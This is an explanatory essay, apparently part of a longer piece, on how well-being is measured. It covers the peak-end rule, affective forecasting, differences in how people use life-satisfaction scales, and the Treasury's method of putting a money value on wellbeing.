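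Kagan has explored a compromise on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are really good. This view explains why friendship does nothing for the hermit while he doesn't enjoy it, and why contentment does little for Sen's widows, whose lives contain hardly anything worth enjoying. It also means that we can't judge how well a person is doing from her health and schooling alone, as we might be tempted to do with the HDI, because they don't show whether she enjoys what she has.

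### Experts and the people concerned

Critics also object that this view lets experts overrule people about their own lives. Sen and Nussbaum answer that governments should generally provide capabilities and leave adults to decide whether to use them. A state can open a clinic without making anyone attend. This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but someone still has to decide which capabilities deserve public money and whose contentment to discount.

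Officials can easily misjudge whether custom has shaped a person's wants. The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) described Muslim women of the Pirzada community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They complained about parts of this life but valued the standing it gave them, and they knew what they would lose by refusing. They were making a considered bargain with few good options, though an outsider might think custom had shaped their wants. More options might help them, but treating their judgement as worthless would be a mistake.

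Sumner thinks Sen's cases don't require an objective theory. If a widow is satisfied because she has never had the chance to expect anything better, her satisfaction isn't authentic in Sumner's sense. Sen has therefore shown that we shouldn't take her report at face value, but not that something can be good for her whatever her own point of view. Sumner also asks why some functionings matter more than others. If it's because the person herself values them, the theory has become subjective, and if it's because someone else does, we still need to know why they are good for her.

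Sumner's theory seems the best reply to Sen, but it gives a government very little to measure. Nobody knows what rating the widow would have given with more information and freedom, so an official who accepted the theory would still want to know whether she was ill and whether she could read. He would treat these facts as evidence about whether to trust her answer, while Nussbaum would treat them as part of how well she was doing. The two would disagree about a well-informed woman who had lost a capability but was still satisfied with her life. Health agencies face this problem when people get used to an illness. Both would accept that the complaints of the women in Andhra Pradesh after the programme were a better guide to their welfare than their earlier silence.

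## Whether choices and memories follow what people live through

If people always chose what would feel best to them, it would make little practical difference whether economists defined utility by choice or by feeling. An economist who saw Joan turn down the job with the long drive could infer that it would have made her less happy. The utilities he drew from her choices would rank her experiences as well as her preferences, so nobody would need to ask her every hour how she felt.

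This would work only if Joan accurately remembered how past experiences felt, could predict how new ones would feel, and then chose the option she expected to feel best. Psychologists and economists have found that people often do none of these things, though how far they fall short depends on the choice.

### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to about 15 °C without telling him. This last part was still painful, but for most students distinctly less so. Some students had the short trial first and others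 the long one. They all expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus some more. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one.

During each trial the students turned a dial to show their discomfort, from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute felt much the same in both. In the long trial's extra half-minute, discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose it. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the preference doesn't depend on reporting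 discomfort from moment to moment.

Kahneman and his co-authors explain the result by what psychologists call the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and its length makes little difference. Suppose a student's discomfort stays at 8 for the first minute of either trial, and is 7, 6 and 5 in the last three ten-second stretches of the long trial. If we add up his discomfort over every ten seconds, as the theory of total utility requires, we get:

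Short trial: 6 × 8 = 48

Long trial: 6 × 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 66

The averages of the worst and last moments are:

Short trial: (8 + 8) / 2 = 8

Long trial: (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5

The long trial causes over a third more discomfort, but he'll remember it as milder. A student who felt no relief would have an average of 8 for both trials, which fits the nearly even split among the 11.

On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments had little to do with their choices (a correlation of 0.16). Their choices were much more closely related to which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80). One student, after comparing the lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

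People also neglect how long an episode lasts when they don't have to remember it. In an earlier experiment, Kahneman and Carol Varey showed people a stranger's supposed ratings of discomfort, from 0 to 10, at five-minute intervals. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort at the end. They had all the figures in front of them, so bad memory can't explain this. They seem to have judged the episode by a few moments that stood out.

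Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) think that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse, and that this has the force of a logical principle. But when they showed people short films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, tripling a film's length had no separate effect on how people rated it afterwards. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many such studies. They found that the peak-end effect, the influence of an experience's most intense and final moments on how people later rate it, was large and stronger than the effect of duration.

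People may neglect length partly because of how researchers ask. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein argued in 2000 that people take a request to rate a whole experience as a question about how good or bad it was on average, which leaves out length. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) reports that people paid more attention to length when Ariely and Loewenstein asked in ways that made this reading less likely. This may explain some of the ratings, but it explains the cold-water choices less convincingly, because those students thought they were deciding how long their own hands would be in the water.

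### A gentler end to a medical test

A colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, is a more realistic test of the rule. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, had patients rate their pain every minute during the procedure, which lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Patients' later judgements of the total pain were strongly related to how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, but patients didn't remember long procedures as particularly bad. The doctors and nurses, who hadn't seen the ratings, judged each patient's suffering in a similar way.

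Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether doctors could improve patients' memory of the procedure by changing how it ended. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. The doctor opened the envelope with the instructions only at the final stage, and so couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

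On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the last three minutes of the colonoscopy averaged 1.7 for patients with the gentler ending and 2.5 for the others. Pain at the worst moment was about the same, at 8.0 and 8.1. Afterwards, patients with the gentler ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 4.9. Among those with the gentler ending, 8.3% ranked the colonoscopy as the worst on a list of eight unpleasant experiences that included a dentist visit and two days in bed with flu, compared with 14.0% of the others.

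The effect on whether patients returned was less certain. Over about five years, 53% of those with the gentler ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories, their reasons for having the test and what the doctors had found. The odds of returning were then 41% higher with the gentler ending, with a plausible range of 2% to 96% higher.

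The trial also doesn't clearly show that people preferred more pain, because patients who had the gentler version may not have suffered more in total. Their procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying pain by time gives about 97 for the gentler version and 99 for the ordinary one. The pain patients remembered was more closely correlated with their average pain (0.56) than with the peak (0.44) or the end (0.33), and only weakly correlated with duration (0.10).

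### Predicting how things will feel

Memory helps Joan less when she considers a job she has never done, because she has to imagine it. People often overestimate how much an event will affect them. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) found that college football fans expected a win or a loss to affect their happiness more than it did. The fans also overestimated how much they would think about the game afterwards. When the researchers first asked them to consider what else would be on their minds, their predictions improved but were still too extreme.

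*Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, lists two later studies that found the same error in sports fans. It also describes kidney patients who expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher, out of 100, a year after a transplant, but reported an improvement of 15. People generally predict correctly whether a change will be good or bad for them, but are much less accurate about how good or bad it will be.

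People also misjudge how long feelings will last. In the six studies reported in *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) found that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after unwelcome events because they didn't account for how well they come to terms with them. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that someone who overestimates how much pleasure a new car will give her, and for how long, might have been better off buying something else.

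Later work has made the error look smaller than these studies suggested. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and to predict how happy they will be in general. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and her colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they'll feel when they think about the event. If so, the two answers are about different things.

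Three weeks before the American presidential election of 2008, researchers asked students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, to imagine that Barack Obama had won, and also to imagine that John McCain had won. Half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about the result. One to three days after Obama's victory, the researchers asked half of each group about their feelings in general and the other half about their feelings towards the result. The analysis covered the 394 students who had clearly preferred one of the candidates.

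Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. They overestimated only when the researchers asked about their feelings in general and left the election out of the later question. In a separate study, most people misread the general question, as Levine and colleagues had suspected, and clarifying it significantly reduced the error. In 2013 Wilson and Gilbert criticised the team's analysis of earlier studies and maintained that the bias was real. Levine and her co-authors replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that their pattern remained after they made the changes their critics wanted.

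People can therefore still make the football fans' error, but in a narrower form. Joan may predict correctly how pleased she'll be whenever she notices her new kitchen, and still pay too much for it because she'll soon stop noticing it. What she pays would then be fair evidence of how she feels about the kitchen, but not of how much it improves her days.

### Choosing what won't make you happiest

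Even a person with perfect memory and foresight might want something other than the most pleasant option. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* by asking people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. Both answers rest on the same beliefs about the options, so a bad forecast can't explain a mismatch between them.

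Researchers asked people which of two imaginary options they would choose and which would make them happier. They surveyed 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with six. On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because random answers would agree half the time.

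The mismatches tended to favor money. In the Denver sample, 12% of people thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, and only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of the students who expected one to make them happier would have chosen the other. When it was between a career they found interesting and a more practical one, 35% expected to be happier in the interesting career but would choose the practical one, and 3% did the reverse. Choices therefore seem to be reasonable evidence of expected happiness when little else is at stake, but much poorer evidence in major life decisions.

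The researchers also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 on the six-point scale for choice. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. For the choice of career, however, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

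People's answers also depended on which kind of happiness researchers asked about. In Denver, 17% of choices conflicted with what people thought would make them feel happier in a typical week, but only 11% conflicted with what they thought would make them more satisfied with life. We would expect this difference if people include things like purpose when they judge their lives as a whole.

The 83% figure is easy to misuse because it describes choices people said they would make, and nobody checked how they would have felt. It also depends on the prices the researchers set. They asked some people in Denver to choose between a career with lasting influence and a better-paid one, at three different salaries. Among those whose answers moved consistently towards the money as the pay rose, 22% chose one career but expected to be happier in the other for at least one salary, compared with an average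 of 12% for any single salary. On the other hand, asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, but 7.4 when separate groups did.

### Mistakes or other aims

One reading of these results is that people often choose badly. Kahneman and colleagues take this view of the cold-water students. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that any would have kept a hand in the warming water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. Most of the students also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which the researchers call "simply wrong". But the students may have been right if they were thinking of average discomfort,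 which in the invented example is about 7.3 in the long trial and 8 in the short one.

The students' choices with money could be mistakes too. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that people trying to be rational give too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as pay, and too little to how they'll feel.

The other reading is that people care about more than how they feel from moment to moment. A student who chooses the practical career may be thinking of his parents, or of what he will have done by sixty. Only 7% of the Cornell students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret it. In a smaller set of questions, Benjamin and colleagues asked students whether they would choose a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. More students chose the freedoms while expecting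 to be happier without them than did the reverse, which is hard to see as a mistake.

The two readings suit different cases. An extra half-minute in cold water adds no meaning to anyone's life, so the first reading seems right there. It seems much less plausible for careers, at least when people put a sense of purpose or their family's happiness above their own happiness. Money and status are harder to classify, because a person can want them for good reasons or out of a habit she would reject if she thought about it.

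A medical test is a mixed case because patients' memory of it can affect whether they return. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of the eight experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. If a gentler ending makes patients more likely to return, even a hedonist can approve of prolonging the procedure to provide one.

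But should a doctor add them only to improve the memory? Kahneman and his co-authors expect that few patients would agree to this in advance, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. This is a problem for the view that well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences, because trying both options usually gives people the best information they can have. A defender of this view could require that people also know how memory misleads them, but we don't yet know what they would then choose.

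Researchers could test this by showing each cold-water student the record from his dial, pointing out the extra half-minute and letting him choose again. If most switched to the short trial, their earlier choice was a mistake by their own standards. If they stuck to the long one, they would seem to value an experience that ends well. Researchers could also tell patients that a sedative will erase all memory of a medical test, then ask them to choose between a short and a long version. Patients who want the long version only for the memory it leaves should lose interest in it.

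For careers, researchers would need a longer study that records what students expect from the jobs they choose, samples their feelings for some years, and asks them about their sense of purpose and their families. A graduate probably hasn't made a mistake if he finds the practical career as dull as he expected, gets the security he wanted and would choose it again, but he probably has if he gets neither pleasure nor security from it. Researchers would have to treat his own verdict with some caution, because people come to terms with what they've chosen and may approve of it for that reason.

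Sometimes people's choices don't match their preferences because being responsible for the outcome affects what they choose. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who has to divide some money. If she decides, she splits it equally, because she would feel responsible for any other result, but she would prefer that someone else decided to give her everything. An official who relied on her choices would conclude that an equal split is best for her. The paper proposes describing each option by the states of mind it produces, using people's own reports as evidence of those states, and then using choices to find out which states they prefer. This could show whether a student would give up some pleasure for a greater sense of purpose, but not whether David would give up anything for a real discovery, because he would be in the same state of mind if his colleagues were only pretending.

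## Whether the same score means the same for different people and at different times

If people's choices and memories don't reliably show how they fare, we could ask them how they are doing now, but we can compare their answers only if a 7 means the same thing for different people and at different times. A person's reporting function, as economists call it, is the rule by which she turns an inner state into a number on a survey scale. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares it to a teacher's marking. Two teachers can agree on how good every essay is, yet one may give higher marks.

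Suppose we could measure satisfaction directly, in units that meant the same for everyone, and that Joan and Colin both have 70 units. Each of them uses 0 for no satisfaction and 10 for the best life they think possible, so each answers

10 × h / m,

where h is the person's satisfaction and m is the satisfaction they imagine in the best possible life. Joan puts m at 100 and answers 7. Colin, who follows the lives of film stars, puts it at 140 and answers 5. A council that went by their answers would try to help Colin first, although he is doing as well as Joan.

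Joan's own answers can mislead the council too. Ten years later she has 84 units, but she has met people who live better than she ever imagined, so her m has risen to 120. She again answers 10 × 84 / 120 = 7, even though her satisfaction has gone up by a fifth.

Fabian builds on a model by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, in which a respondent has to decide what to take into account, how much each thing matters, and which possible lives the scale should cover. She may decide differently each time she answers. A shopkeeper may think mostly about the shop if he answers at the end of the financial year, and mostly about his family if he answers at Christmas.

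### Three ways back to a 7

Suppose Joan answered 7 before her back began to hurt, 4 in the first year of pain, and 7 again six years later. Her satisfaction fell from 70 to 40 in that first year, while her m stayed at 100. The second 7 has at least three possible explanations.

She may have adapted, meaning she has grown used to the pain and really feels better. In that case, her satisfaction is back at 70 and her m is still 100.

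Or her satisfaction may have barely moved, from 40 to 42, while the best life she thinks she could have has fallen to 60. Psychologists call this scale norming. The points on the scale now mean something different to her, though she is faring about as well as before.

Fabian also describes a changed reference point, where the new standard itself makes Joan feel better. She starts comparing herself with other people who have bad backs. Her m falls to 80, and her satisfaction rises to 56 because she now considers herself lucky. Gratitude exercises are supposed to work this way.

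An official who saw only the three answers would conclude that the pain had stopped lowering Joan's satisfaction, and would be right if she has adapted. But if she has only changed her scale, she is 28 units worse off, and if she has changed her reference point, she is 14 units worse off. Researchers face the same uncertainty when people with spinal injuries report fairly high satisfaction a few years after their accidents. Fabian cites a review of 19 patient studies that found changes of scale were common, went in both directions and were generally small.

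People may also change what their scores mean because they are nearing the top of the scale. Someone who already answers 8 and expects her life to keep improving may keep answering 8 for years so that she doesn't reach the top score too early. Fabian suggests that this could be why average satisfaction in rich countries rarely rises above 8.

### Looking for changes of scale

New Zealand uses a lottery to choose among Tongans who apply to move there, which lets researchers compare winners with similar people who lost. Two to five years after the lottery, researchers asked both groups to place themselves on a ten-step ladder, with the poor at the bottom and the rich at the top. The migrants had higher incomes, but they put themselves no higher than the people who stayed in Tonga. Yet they placed themselves 0.75 of a step above where they remembered being before they moved. Fabian takes this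 to show that their scale had changed, because they thought they had become better off but gave the answer we would expect if they hadn't moved.

Sceptics blame faulty memory. In one experiment, students rated their study skills at 6 out of 10 both before and after a course that objectively taught them nothing. But after the course they remembered starting at 4, apparently because they assumed it must have helped. The Tongans might likewise have remembered their earlier lives as worse than they had rated them at the time, because they assumed that moving to a richer country must have improved their lives.

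Fabian designed a survey to make this explanation less likely. He asked 278 master's students and a sample of 1,050 Australians, representative by age, gender and location, to draw a line showing their satisfaction with life over the past ten years. They also rated their present satisfaction from 1 to 10 and estimated the rating they would have given ten years earlier. Poor memory should distort both the line and the estimated past rating. If someone draws a steep climb but rates both dates a 7, a change in what a 7 means to them is therefore a more likely explanation than poor memory.

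Of the 1,328 people, 71 drew a line that ended at least 3.5 points above or below where it began, but gave identical ratings for the two dates. Another 11 drew a change of 7 points or more but gave ratings only one point apart. These two groups were 6.2% of the sample, which Fabian calls encouragingly low. Another 98 people gave ratings that moved in the opposite direction to their line, and including them raises the figure to 13.6%.

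Some of those 98 may have been careless, and others in the sample may need a very large improvement before they raise their rating by a point. Drawing a line, unlike choosing two numbers, may also tempt people to tell a story of progress. Fabian admits that the survey can't prove scale norming, since he didn't ask people what their numbers meant. But it does suggest that some people can feel their lives have become much better without rating them higher.

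### Questions with the same answer for everyone

To correct for differences in how people use a scale, researchers need them to rate something they all see the same way. One approach is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whose life respondents rate on the same scale as their own. If Colin gives the imaginary person a 4 and Joan gives her a 6, he probably rates more harshly than Joan does. According to Fabian, Denmark fell from first place to fifth when researchers used vignettes to correct life satisfaction scores in ten European countries.

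The economist Angus Deaton doubts that people who read the same vignette have the same life in mind. A few lines leave out a good deal, and respondents may fill the gaps from their own lives. A rich man and a poor man could then use the scale in the same way and still rate the same vignette differently.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people 18 calibration questions, each meant to have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were vignettes. The rest were visual questions unrelated to anyone's life, which asked how dark a grey circle was, how curvy some lines were or how large a region was on an invented continent. Respondents answered on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"), and used the same slider to rate 33 aspects of their own well-being.

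The researchers found that they could describe each person's use of the slider fairly well with two numbers, a shift and a stretch. The shift says how far the person's answers lie above or below other people's near the middle of the range. The stretch says how far apart she spreads them. If w is the answer that people would give on average to a particular state, someone in that state answers

r = 60 + shift + stretch × (w − 60),

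apart from random error. The 60 is the centre that Benjamin and colleagues estimated from their data.

Suppose Colin rates three circles at 36, 52 and 68, and the averages for the same circles are 40, 60 and 80. Where others say 60 he says 52, so his shift is −8. His answers span 32 points where theirs span 40, so his stretch is 0.8. He rates his satisfaction with life at 56. Solving the equation for w gives

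w = 60 + (56 − 60 + 8) / 0.8 = 65.

Joan rates the same circles at 42, 66 and 90, which gives her a shift of 6 and a stretch of 1.2. She rates her satisfaction at 72, so her corrected score is 60 + (72 − 60 − 6) / 1.2 = 65. Their answers were 16 points apart, but after the correction they are equally satisfied.

Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting one person's score this way because the estimates are too rough. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in estimating a person's stretch (one standard error) was 0.27. If Colin had rated his satisfaction at 80, the correction would give 95. But if his real stretch were lower by that much, at 0.53, it would give 113, which is above the top of the scale. The researchers instead estimate averages, variation and relationships for whole groups, where much of the error cancels out.

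The correction also assumes that, on average, people use the slider for their lives as they use it for the calibration questions. This seems to be only partly true. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in how people answered the calibration questions came from general habits, and the rest were specific to the topic. People who gave higher ratings to circles and lines also tended to rate their own lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. Vignettes may better capture how people rate lives in particular, or people may simply read their own lives into them, as Deaton feared.

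### What the correction changed

The main sample consisted of 3,358 Americans recruited in 2022 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers excluded another 2,612 people who finished the survey but failed quality checks or hadn't given the necessary personal details. The remaining participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

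Survey respondents used the slider very differently. A typical shift was about 8 points up or down, and 95% of the stretch factors were between 0.4 and 1.6. If two people at the ends of that range both improved by what others would call 10 points, one would report a gain of 4 and the other 16. But age, income, education and the other personal characteristics in the survey explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% of the variation in stretch factors. Most of the differences were between people within the same group, which is reassuring for anyone comparing groups.

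In Benjamin and colleagues' analysis, the correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with things like income, marriage and unemployment, but it made more difference for anxiety. Different groups use the slider in much the same way near 70, the average for life satisfaction, and differ more around 55, the average for being free of anxiety. The correction also cut the variation in well-being between people by more than half. About four-fifths of this reduction came from removing random error, and the rest came from adjusting for differences in how people used the slider.

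As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. If the ratings tracked height perfectly, the coefficient linking the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Here too, part of the improvement must come from removing random error. Height is also an easier case than satisfaction, because people agree on what makes someone tall.

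The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of working papers, released two reviews of the study in 2025. Both reviewers admired it. Alberto Prati doubted that large surveys would have room for many extra questions, and noted that nobody yet knows how well the method works with the two or three they might realistically include. He suspects that cost is also why few surveys have adopted vignettes in twenty years. Caspar Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable samples, and a direct comparison with older correction methods. Benjamin and his co-authors replied that they would consider these points in a revised version, which will add a large representative sample of Americans.

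### One scale in 65 countries

Psychologists can also check whether groups answer alike by using several questions about the same thing, instead of circles or vignettes. Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, did this with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which has five statements about how well one's life is going. They used answers from 56,968 people in 65 countries and 40 languages.

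The method treats each answer as a sign of an underlying level of satisfaction, s. A person's answer to one statement is

x = a + b·s + error,

where b is how steeply answers rise with satisfaction and a is the answer when s is zero. Researchers then ask how much of this equation is the same in every group, a property they call measurement invariance. It comes in levels, and each one permits more comparisons.

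At the configural level, all five statements reflect a single underlying sense of satisfaction in every group. This makes it reasonable to use the scale within each country, but not yet to compare scores between countries.

At the metric level, b is also the same. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether satisfaction rises more steeply with financial security in Chile than in Japan. They still can't compare averages. Suppose b is 1 in both countries, but a is 3 in Chile and 2 in Japan. If a Chilean and a Japanese person both have s = 2, the Chilean would answer 5 and the Japanese person 4, so the Chilean would look more satisfied.

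At the scalar level, the intercept a is the same too. People who are equally satisfied then give the same answers on average, and a difference between two groups' average answers reflects a difference in satisfaction.

Swami and colleagues found that the scale reached the scalar level across gender and age groups. Women and men had nearly identical average scores. Across countries and languages, the scale reached only the metric level. When the researchers required *a* to be the same in every country, an index of how well the equation fitted the data, for which 0.95 counts as good, dropped from 0.96 to 0.85.

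They then settled for partial scalar invariance, which requires only some of the statements to work alike everywhere. Those statements anchor the comparison. This worked once they excluded Iraq, Nigeria and the Arabic-speaking sample from the United Arab Emirates. All five statements worked alike in only seven of the 72 national groups. Some countries had more than one group because people there answered in different languages.

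Earlier studies that compared countries had mostly failed to get even this far, so the result is encouraging. But most participants answered online, and they may not have been representative of their countries. The method can also detect when one statement works differently from the other four, but not when people in some country give higher answers to all five because boasting is polite there. Those results would look the same as if people were more satisfied. And because the method needs several statements, it can't be used to check the single 0-to-10 question that governments usually ask.

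### Has happiness stood still?

The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in the 1970s that richer people report being happier than poorer people, but that a country's average happiness often stays flat through decades of economic growth. He thought that people want more as they get more, so they end up no more satisfied than before. If he was right, governments that pursue growth to make people happier will mostly fail.

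Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, explore the possibility that Americans became more satisfied but also began to give the same level of satisfaction a lower score. They call this rescaling, which is another name for scale norming. Easterlin argues that rising aspirations reduce the satisfaction people get from a given income, while in Prati and Senik's explanation they reduce only the score people give to a given level of satisfaction. Either process would produce the same flat trend in reported satisfaction, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that nobody has managed to separate the two.

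Their method relies on questions about the past. Suppose a country's average is 6.0 in two surveys five years apart. In the second survey, people also rate where they stood five years earlier, and that average is 5.5. If they remember correctly, they are rating the past on today's scale, where the old 6.0 corresponds to a 5.5, so by today's standards they have gained half a point.

To express the gain on the old scale, Prati and Senik have to make an assumption about how the scale changed. If the whole scale moved up by the same amount, satisfaction is now 6.0 + (6.0 − 5.5) = 6.5. If the bottom stayed fixed and the top moved up, satisfaction is now 6.0 × 6.0 / 5.5, or about 6.55. Repeating the calculation from one survey to the next gives a corrected history of satisfaction.

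In the United States, the corrected figures rose from 1959 to 2008, along with income, health and education. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected average fell sharply. The corrected figures also fell during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when reported satisfaction in many countries hardly changed.

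The results depend on people's memories. Prati and Senik allow for errors, but they assume that the average error is the same however long ago the period was. Their earlier work gives reason to doubt this. Prati and Senik (2022) found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people overstate how much theirs have got worse. If so, people in a contented country would remember the past as worse than it was, and people in a country at war would remember it as better. Those errors would produce a rising line for America and a falling one for Ukraine even if nobody had changed their scale.

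The case for rescaling is stronger in Ukraine, because it is hard to believe that an invasion left people as satisfied as before. The American case has no such independent support. Income and health improved, but Easterlin questioned whether such improvements made people more satisfied.

### Which comparisons to trust

Comparing a person's answers over time removes the effect of any habit that stays the same, such as Colin's low marking, but some habits soon change. When Benjamin and colleagues tested people again after about seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretches had persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifts. A one-point change in Joan's answer is therefore weak evidence that her life has changed. The average change among thousands of people is much better evidence, unless something has happened that would make them all revise their scales together, such as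 a serious illness or a move to another country. In those cases it makes sense to also ask them whether life is better or worse than before, although that answer relies on memory.

Comparisons between large groups in one country have the best support, particularly for life satisfaction. They are safer still when researchers assign a treatment at random, because people who tend to give low or high scores will then be spread evenly between the groups. This doesn't hold if the treatment changes how people score themselves, as a course in gratitude might.

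The evidence supports comparing the correlates of satisfaction across countries more than comparing average scores. When countries next to each other in a ranking differ by only a tenth of a point, their order means little, as Denmark's fall to fifth place suggests. Very large gaps are harder to dismiss. If countries differ in how they use the scale about as much as individual Americans do, the typical difference would be less than one point out of ten, and only an extraordinary one would produce a gap of three. But nobody has yet asked enough calibration questions in enough countries to know whether that assumption is right.

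Comparisons between decades are the least secure. Neither flat scores nor rising corrected scores show whether people's lives improved. Surveys could make future comparisons easier by including the same few vignettes every year. Circles would be less useful, because people's idea of the best possible life can change while their idea of a dark circle stays the same. Fabian's simpler suggestion is to ask people in each survey to describe in a sentence or two what every point on the scale means to them, and then check whether the descriptions change.

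## Whether a regression can put a price on well-being

Even if everyone used the 0-to-10 scale in the same way, a council would still need to know what a gain in satisfaction is worth in money before it could weigh the gain against a project's cost. It could ask people what they would pay, but people often predict their own feelings badly. Economists can instead use surveys to estimate how much less satisfied people are when they are out of work and how much more satisfied they are with a higher income, then calculate how much extra income would make up for being out of work. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, calls this wellbeing valuation. Respondents only have to say how satisfied they are, without working out what a job or a quiet street is worth.

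### From satisfaction to pounds

The usual tool is regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while holding the others fixed. A simple version is

satisfaction = a + b · ln(income) − c · U + other factors + error,

where U is 1 for someone who is unemployed and 0 for someone who has a job. The logarithm makes each doubling of income add the same amount to satisfaction, whether from £10,000 to £20,000 or from £50,000 to £100,000. Because income has its own place in the equation, c covers only what unemployment does apart from reducing income, such as taking away a person's routine and company.

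Let y be a worker's income, and y* the income that would leave her equally satisfied without a job. Then b · ln(y*) − c = b · ln(y), which gives

y* = y × exp(c/b).

Suppose she earns £25,000, and one economist estimates that b is 0.3 and c is 0.7. She would need 25,000 × exp(0.7/0.3), or about £258,000 a year. If another economist estimates that b is 0.4 and c is 0.6, she would need about £112,000. They agree that money helps and unemployment hurts, and their estimates of each effect differ by only a tenth of a point on the satisfaction scale. But the price depends on the ratio of c to b, and the exponential magnifies any difference in that ratio.

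Both estimates can easily be wrong by more than that. An illness may make someone lose her job and feel miserable. If the economist has no data on health, he'll blame unemployment for some of the misery, and his price will be too high. Cheerfulness may help people earn more, which would make money seem to improve well-being more than it does and make the price too low. Or people may earn more by working long hours that wear them out, which would hide some of the benefit of the money.

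HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which is a technical review and not government policy, lists estimates of b from 0.13 to about 2. Some come from lottery winners, since luck decides who wins. Here is what several of them would imply for the same worker if c were 0.7:

| Evidence on income | b | Income that makes up for unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | £5.5 million |
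| Large Swedish lottery wins, long-run effect | 0.35 to 0.50 | £185,000 to £101,000 |
| British lottery wins, short-run effect | 1.7 | £38,000 |
| British people's choices in an experiment | 1.96 | £36,000 |

Even the lottery studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. The Swedish study measured satisfaction years after wins of over $100,000, while the British one measured the immediate effect of small wins. The Treasury's reviewers thought the short-run effect was closer to what cost-benefit analysis needs, which is the trade-off a person would accept now. They granted that the long-run effect might better reflect how people fare, but it produced prices many times higher than people say they would pay.

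### The Treasury's price for a point

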